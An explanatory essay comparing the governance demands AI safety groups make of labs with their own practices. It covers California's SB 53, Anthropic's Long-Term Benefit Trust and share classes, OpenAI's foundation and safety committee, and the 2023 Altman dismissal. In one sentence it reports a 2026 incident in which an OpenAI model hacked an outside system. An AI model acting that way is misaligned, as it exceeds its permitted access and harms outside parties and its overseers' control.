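# Do AI safety organizations meet the governance standards they ask of others?

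## What AI safety groups ask of AI companies

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy about the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do by helping people make weapons, breaking into computer systems, or escaping its operators' control. Much of the field's public work consists of asking the companies that build the most capable models to publish more, let outsiders check their claims, and leave their staff free to warn about dangers. The organizations making these requests also have employees, boards, donors and confidential information, and some of them build AI models. Critics have therefore asked whether the field follows the rules it proposes, and whether it matters if it does not.

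AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models, and several of them present safety as part of their purpose. Safety nonprofits are charities and similar organizations that research AI's risks, test for them or campaign about them. Evaluators test a lab's models or review its safety claims from outside. METR and Apollo Research are among the best known, and many evaluators are also nonprofits. Grant-makers fund much of this work. The largest for years has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour.

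People move easily among these organizations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists such moves in its author notes. Of its thirteen writers, one has since gone to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving and one to the state office that receives the labs' incident reports. One of its five advisers, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI. Other writers work at GovAI, a research nonprofit, and at Transluce, an evaluator. None of this is improper, and the notes are good disclosure, but the moves show that the field is small and that a list of current employers can omit important ties.

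Labs and nonprofits also lobby together. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the California law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A coalition that included AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

### The five demands

Disclosure comes first, because outsiders can check little else without it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law those groups sponsored, opens with a call for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers". To comply, a lab must publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must also publish test results at each release and explain every later change to the framework. A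 nonprofit could similarly disclose its main funders, board, spending and agreements with the labs it studies. SB 53 lets a lab redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, a rule that a nonprofit could easily adopt.

The second demand is for an independent board with real power. Independent directors have no job, significant financial stake or close personal tie that would bias their oversight of management. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that they "do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient". One such structure is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.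 In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and the company must report its progress to shareholders but not to the public.

Independent board members achieve little without power. *How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier that came partly from GovAI, gives the example of Axon, which makes tasers. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned when the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Resigning was the strongest action they could take. The paper also points out that part-time directors depend on management for their information. Full compliance therefore means a majority of independent directors who can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, and who can find out what is happening in the company without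 relying on that executive.

Calls for outside audits vary in strength. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that an ethics board could commission one. Moses (2026) goes further in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers: "Forcing labs to accept more independent outside evaluators is high priority." A lab complies when a competent outsider, with enough access to find problems, checks its conduct against a stated standard and publishes at least a summary. For a nonprofit, "audit" usually means an audit of its accounts, which is much narrower. An accountant can confirm that the money was spent as the books show without learning whether the research is sound or the board is paying attention.

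Some advocates of outside checks want them to be voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government license several competing private certifiers and that labs choose whether to join, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball worried that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. That concern seems fair, but a voluntary scheme allows the labs with the most to hide to stay out.

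A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to people who can act on it. Schuett and his co-authors imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. In such cases, they write, "whistleblower protection is vital". To comply, a company needs a written policy, a way of reporting that bypasses the manager in question, and contracts that don't prevent employees from using it. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee to criticize the employer, can make even the best written policy ineffective.

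The last demand concerns conflicts of interest, which are private ties or stakes that could bias someone's official judgment. *Right to Warn* raises this concern when it refers to "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Having a conflict is not an offence. A grant-maker's employee who lives with the head of an applicant charity has one even if both are honest. The usual remedy is to declare the conflict and then recuse oneself, which means leaving the room and not voting when the matter comes up. An organization complies by keeping a written policy, a register of interests and a record of recusals.

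An outsider with a web browser and some patience can apply a rough test to each demand.

| Demand | Test |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Can a stranger find the policies, the board members and the main funders without asking anyone, with a reason for whatever is missing? |
| Independent board with real power | Do most directors have no job, stake or close tie that would bias them, and do the governing documents let them dismiss the chief executive? |
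| Outside audit | Has a named outsider checked the organization against a stated standard and published at least a summary? |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Is the policy public, does it offer a route around management, and may former staff criticize the organization? |
| Handling of conflicts of interest | Is the policy public, and can a reader find a case in which someone declared an interest and stepped aside? |

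### What the law already requires

For the largest labs, part of this list is now law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their risk assessments at each release, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Any developer covered by the law who finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the authorities within 24 hours. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

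Of the five demands, SB 53 goes furthest on disclosure, but labs give their assessments of risk from internal use to the state in confidence. The act has no rule on who sits on a lab's board. A lab must describe its approach to using outside assessors and state how far they took part, but a lab that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final act has no such requirement.

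SB 53's special whistleblower protection is narrow. It applies to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Late amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such changes weakened safeguards critics had sought. "Illusion" is a little strong, since METR's (2026) summary of the new laws notes that every employee based in California is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53 or another statute to the government. The law still leaves a gap for an engineer outside the risk team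 who sees something dangerous but lawful.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act did not cover the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked an outside system. Most of the act's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that Illinois has gone further and passed the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the lab, and will check whether the lab followed its procedures, "but not whether the models are safe", in METR's words.

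California has since passed two laws about auditors. One creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, and the other requires anyone who audits AI systems to register. Moses points out that neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), issued by the Governor of California on 18 November, includes a non-binding recommendation for mandatory outside oversight.

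The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch set out the rules in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit that grades AI labs in a regular index. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. The directive protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and it requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the report. It protects people who go to the press only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether a risk that arises only from a lab's internal use of a model would qualify. An organization needs its own internal reporting channel only once it has 50 employees,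 a threshold that matters for charities.

Charity law has different requirements. Most American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone may read. It shows income, spending, directors' names and senior staff pay, often after a delay of a year or more. Public charities may remove donors' names from the public copy. Private foundations, a common legal form for grant-makers, file a variant that lists every grant. The form also includes questions about whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower policy and audited accounts. A charity may lawfully answer no, since federal tax law does not require the policies. Some states add further requirements. California, for example, requires an audit once a charity's yearly revenue reaches $2 million.

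British law is stricter about who governs charities. Charity trustees in England and Wales are usually unpaid and must by law avoid or manage conflicts of interest. The Charity Commission, the regulator, keeps a public register of charities and their trustees and publishes the accounts of all but the smallest. Larger charities need a full audit, and smaller ones a lighter review. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects charity workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Charities do not have to name their donors or let outsiders review their research.

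A hypothetical research charity in California has twelve staff and $1.5 million a year. Its three directors are the executive director, a co-founder who now works at an AI lab, and an employee of the grant-maker that supplies most of the money. The charity files Form 990 on time, answers "no" to the form's policy questions, has no audit and removes the grant-maker's name from the public copy. All of this can be legal. Yet the charity has no clearly independent director, no outside check, no written way for employees to raise concerns and no procedure for handling conflicts of interest when the board discusses the lab or the grant. The grant-maker's employee may watch management closely but can hardly judge the grant-maker impartially. The charity does somewhat better on disclosure, because its pay and spending are public and a determined reader might find the grant in the grant-maker's own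 return.

### Breaking a rule, owing it, and being right

Calling the invented charity hypocritical if it campaigns for audits of labs would confuse three separate questions. One is the factual question of whether an organization has broken a rule it adopted for itself. A lab that ignores its own published framework has done so, but the charity has adopted no rule on audits that it could break.

SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and its revenue threshold exempts most of them from the heavier duties. A supporter of that law can consistently argue that a group of twelve researchers needs fewer governance rules than a company whose product might help someone make a weapon. But Illinois forbids an auditor of any size to hold a financial interest in the lab it audits, because an audit is useful only if people trust the auditor. An evaluator therefore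 has a weaker claim to exemption from conflict-of-interest rules than from, for example, incident-reporting rules.

An organization's governance can affect how much weight outsiders should give its findings, but not whether those findings are true. A badly governed charity might report that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If anyone can rerun the test, the charity's governance should have very little effect on how much weight the report gets. If only the charity had access to the model, readers are relying on its word, and a hidden tie to the lab or to a rival gives them reason to rely on it less.

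A grade against the five demands answers none of these questions alone, but it supplies the facts for all of them. Four levels are enough:

- Met: public documents satisfy the test, and no known episode contradicts them.
- Partly met: the organization satisfies some of the test, or satisfies it on paper while its record shows a lapse.
- Not met: the evidence shows that the policy, power or check is missing, or that the organization has overridden it.
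- Cannot be checked: the public record does not settle the matter either way.

The fourth level counts against an organization on disclosure, because the organization has not made its policy public. It does not prove other failings, since a charity may have an excellent conflicts policy that it has not published.

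## Who can overrule management at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

Charters, prospectuses and agreements with regulators are the best evidence on whether a lab has an independent board with real power, because they bind the company and lawyers draft them with care. The public can read far more of them than it could two years ago. OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, and a year later Anthropic published its own governance arrangements because it wanted to sell shares to the public.

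At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies at least partly independent of management have some power to dismiss the chief executive and to stop a release.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. But shareholders normally elect the directors, and shareholders who care mainly about profit can elect people who agree with them. Anthropic wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors earn money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but elect some of its directors.

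Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, in 2023 and gave all of it to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock earns no money but carries the right to elect and remove directors. Under the plan in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that right would grow in stages until the trust chose a majority of the board. The plan calls for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

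Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders and choose directors, who supervise those leaders. The prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could do so only through the directors it chooses.

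An Anthropic trustee who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the other trustees. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. This could easily take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is therefore better suited to changing who runs Anthropic than to stopping a particular release.

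It is also unclear whether a release decision has to reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for this in the prospectus.

The trustees have strong financial independence. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The other current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed for its offering in October.

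That seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). No evidence suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might one day want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Stubbs's tie to Anthropic is weaker than a job prospect or a financial stake. As an adviser to a Harvard faculty, Stubbs helped it obtain access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

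Anthropic's founders also helped choose the first trustees, who then began choosing their successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' involvement could preserve the mission or produce trustees who rarely disagree with the founders, and the documents don't show which.

### Four votes against three

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. Shortly before the offering, according to loops, common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably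 because of a conflict of interest.

Suppose management wants to release a model that every director elected by the trust thinks is too dangerous. With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors would win by four votes to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote would be tied at three, and under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties, so the release would go ahead.

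A vote on whether to dismiss Dario Amodei would go differently, because the chief executive could not break a tie when personally conflicted, and a vote on one's own job is a clear conflict. A three–three tie would normally defeat the motion, and Amodei would stay. If the conflict also barred Amodei from casting an ordinary vote, the trust's directors would win three to two.

The trust could have solved this problem by appointing someone. According to loops's list of directors, all four of the trust's seats were filled for only about five weeks, from Narasimhan's appointment in mid-April 2026 until Kreps left on 22 May. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, and loops thought the trust "should really get on filling" it. Finding a good director can take time, so the delay doesn't prove neglect, but it left the trust without a working majority in the months when Anthropic was preparing to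 go public.

The tie-break rule comes from the old charter, which Anthropic had to amend to create the new shares for its offering. Readers can check the final prospectus and the new charter to see whether the rule survived and whether Kreps has a successor. If the rule survived and Kreps has no successor, the chief executive can still win a split vote on a release.

### What the public offering changed

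Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed on 26 October, describes the company's structure as "novel". The company has five classes of stock, three of which exist only for their voting rights.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
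| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Shareholders decide most questions by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they win even if every other shareholder opposes them, and issuing more shares does not dilute their majority. According to the filing, buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

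The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. These figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to documents filed with the prospectus and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

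The Class F share gives the founders power as a group. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. A 70–30 split among Class A holders would produce the same split in the Class F votes, so these ordinary shareholders would in effect decide. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company.

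Founder control of this kind is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is unusual. The trust and the founders now choose the entire board, and outside investors have lost the one seat they used to fill.

The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If investors are the main threat to safety, the founders' votes are a second safeguard behind the trust. But the founders are also the management, or much of it. Their 50.1% protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits, but it does not protect the public from a mistake by the founders, so only the trust's four seats can count towards the demand for independent oversight.

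The trust is meant to make Anthropic's board more independent, but it also exempts the company from a Nasdaq rule on independence. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need the usual independent committee to nominate directors. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The practical effect may be small, since the trust elects its own directors whatever the committee proposes. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and Liddell, were directors elected by the trust.

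When the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. An investor would then need several annual elections to replace the directors, and could never vote on the trust's seats. The filing also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but a hostile holder would presumably choose directors who interpret them loosely.

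### Who could remove the trust

In 2024, critics found what looked like a serious weakness in Anthropic's trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a failsafe. Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust was a real check or one that a few big investors could remove when it became inconvenient. The critics suspected that Amazon and Google might hold a large part of the votes.

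Anthropic argued in its defence that the design was untested and that someone had to be able to repair it. The supermajority required for changes would rise as the trust gained power. The company also said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and could not count towards a supermajority. The 2026 prospectus is consistent with that, since business partners mainly hold Class N stock. This was a good answer to the concern about those two investors, but Anthropic kept the threshold secret.

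A vote of 85% of shareholders could reportedly remove the trust, but that figure dates from before the offering and may describe rules that Anthropic has since replaced. If the threshold applied to general votes after the offering, neither the investors nor the founders could reach it alone. The investors have at most 49.9% of the votes, and the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

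The prospectus appears to give a different answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few specified matters, is probably part of how they can do this. According to Rijo, employees lose that stock if they go to work for a rival.

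This would protect the trust from outside investors, but not from founders and employees acting together. They could plausibly unite at a firm where nearly everyone owns shares and many believe in the mission. Employees could also be a check, because founders who wanted to remove the trust would have to win over the people most likely to understand what they were doing. The arrangement works best if the staff disagree with the founders when the founders are wrong.

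In early October 2026 loops complained that Anthropic's trust agreement was secret and called on the company to publish it. On 26 October Anthropic filed the agreement publicly with its prospectus, as one of 33 exhibits. The agreement had by then governed a leading AI lab for three years. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but did so because of securities law.

Some specialists worry less about the trust's strength than about its purpose. Mowshowitz thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' careers in public health, defence policy, economics and physics support that view. People with such backgrounds may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is hiding something, but they would rely on others to tell them whether a technical safety argument is wrong.

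Anthropic's rating is "partly met" on the demand for an independent board with real power. Its trust can elect a board majority that could dismiss the chief executive, which is more than most companies offer. But the trust left that majority incomplete for months, and insiders can apparently overrule the trust.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but controls it through a separate right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that right.

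Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals. Those would have left the nonprofit mainly giving away money, with little control over the company. OpenAI's structure also has an advantage that Anthropic's lacks, because California's attorney general, who supervises charities, has an interest in the agreement and holds a signed copy.

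The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model. The committee may do this even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which matters because a lab could set its thresholds too low. The Decoder reported that the committee, in its earlier form, could delay a release "along with the full board" until the lab had dealt with safety concerns. The newer wording gives the power to the committee itself and includes halting a release.

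On paper, OpenAI's committee is the most direct check on management at any of the labs considered here, because it can act on the model itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to work through directors.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, however, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands if the committee does nothing. If releases required the committee's approval, management would have to persuade it. Instead, the committee has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious and confront the chief executive, perhaps days before a launch. Its part-time members may also depend on management for the facts, a weakness that Schuett and colleagues identified in ethics boards.

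A larger weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. A director might, as a member of the company's board, approve a budget that depends on releasing a new model by June. If the committee warned the foundation in May that the company was cutting corners, the same director would have to judge, on the foundation's behalf, whether the company's directors should lose their seats. That conflict could distort even an honest director's judgment. Aprill said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

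OpenAI has taken some steps against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed as a director Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This arrangement is sensible because an observer learns what the business is planning without sharing responsibility for its profits, and Christiano can judge technical arguments that most directors would have to take on trust. Kolter and Christiano can raise concerns, but they need the support of directors who sit on both boards to win a vote.

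OpenAI therefore also earns "partly met". The foundation has the legal power to replace the company's directors and its committee can stop a release, but too many of the people supervising the business also help to run it. Outsiders have trouble judging how well the arrangement works in practice because, as Aprill put it, companies are "not required to make very much public" about their governance.

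### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. According to press reports in 2021, they had considered a structure used by nonprofits because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. The lab's managers therefore answer to a parent company whose founders hold most of the shareholder votes.

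DeepMind has an internal Institutional Review Committee, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, oversaw its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Internal reviewers can improve a decision, but they work for the people whose decisions they review. DeepMind therefore does not meet the demand for an independent board, though the criticism belongs mainly to Google, its owner, which refused the lab's request for a better arrangement.

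Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, according to press reports in 2025. Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

The public lost little legally when xAI gave up its benefit status, since that status gives outsiders almost no way to enforce the mission. The episode reflects much worse on Musk's consistency, because he was asking a court to hold a rival to its founding purpose in the same months that xAI dropped its formal commitment to its own. The lawsuit's claims could still be correct. xAI is also rated "not met" on having an independent board, and unlike DeepMind, it had no parent company to block one.

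### Whether anyone would use these powers

A charter may give trustees the power to remove a director, but a reader can't tell from the charter whether they would use that power when it mattered, such as under pressure from the company's president just before a launch.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control of an AI system from institutional control. Technical control means that someone is able to monitor and stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Most arguments about AI safety concern technical control. The charters of Anthropic and OpenAI concern institutional control, but they mostly address authority, which is only one of its four parts.

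The paper asks labs to state publicly who inside the lab can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A satisfactory answer must name a person, a date and a number that others can measure. The lab must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. Until then, the paper calls the power to stop "a claim, not a fact".

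The two labs' documents only partly meet this standard. OpenAI can give a date, October 2025, and name the chair of its safety committee, although the power belongs to the committee as a whole. Anthropic can name its trustees and directors but apparently has no written rule on which of them must approve a dangerous release. Neither the memorandum nor the prospectus is a document that would normally record how often a challenge changed a decision, so a reader of the memorandum would not know if OpenAI's committee had quietly delayed a launch.

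The test may be unfair to powers that work by deterrence. If managers expect the safety committee to refuse a model, they may never submit it, and the committee would then have no refusals on record. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They care more about how many decisions changed after someone challenged them than about how many were stopped, and they accept a drill in place of a real emergency. A lab could run a drill cheaply by giving its board a realistic but invented safety report and having an outside observer record how long the directors took to decide and whether management accepted their decision.

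The pressure against using such a power is large and growing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only by selling a great deal of AI. Some of its suppliers now also have reasons to want rapid growth. Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). These companies can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they can still make a delay expensive, and directors who can lawfully ignore investors may still worry about how to pay the bills. This matters more now that labs have weakened their own pledges to pause.

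Others fear that independent directors will use their powers badly. Fried and Reiter argue, according to a summary in Governance Intelligence, that directors who answer to no investor can damage both the company and the mission they are meant to protect. Their main example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The board undoubtedly had the legal authority to dismiss him, but he returned within days and most of the directors left.

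## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The following Tuesday it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode is a rare test of how effective a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive is when the staff and the main investor want that person to stay.

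### Six directors

Six people sat on the board that morning. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, ran it, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) said in announcing the dismissal that a majority of the board was independent. This was true of the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, but outsiders made up only half of the original six.

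The outsiders held no equity in OpenAI, though some had other ties. Quora was a large customer of OpenAI, which said it was helpful to have a customer on the board (9to5Mac, 2024). Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who had held an OpenAI board seat under the terms of a grant, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. These connections didn't disqualify Toner from judging Altman, but they became awkward a day later, when the board discussed a merger with Anthropic.

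Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but saw no chance of it while most directors were friendly with Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025. The departures gave him that chance. If a simple majority was enough, dismissing Altman would have required five of nine votes before the departures and required four of six in November. Only four directors were neither Altman nor Brockman, so all four had to agree.

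### From Friday to Tuesday

The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

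McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That weekend, the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea. He remembered that Toner was the most supportive director and that he was very unhappy about it, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account is one man's memory two years later. If it is right, a director with a social link to Anthropic's leaders favoured giving them control of a rival, and no public record shows whether the board discussed that link.

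Murati spent her two days in charge trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article. The board had apparently hired him without showing him any.

On Monday most of the staff (more than 700 of about 770 employees, according to press reports at the time) signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

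Money was probably one reason to sign. Many employees held equity, and according to press reports they would soon have a chance to sell some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But one signatory, whose public post Search Engine Journal reproduced, was in the United States on a work visa with a green card application pending, and knew many colleagues in a similar position who had also signed. For them, losing a job could have meant leaving the country, though Microsoft's offer of work made that risk easier to take.

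Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI without getting a seat on its board. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would have a larger role in OpenAI's governance. According to Courthouse News, Nadella later testified that he had asked directors for specifics but got no clear answers, and he called the affair "amateur city". The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and much of the staff.

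That subsidiary probably did more to weaken the board than a Microsoft director could have. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible, though it shocked many people. A charity that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to survive at any cost. But Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, so OpenAI's collapse would have moved much of its work to an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it.

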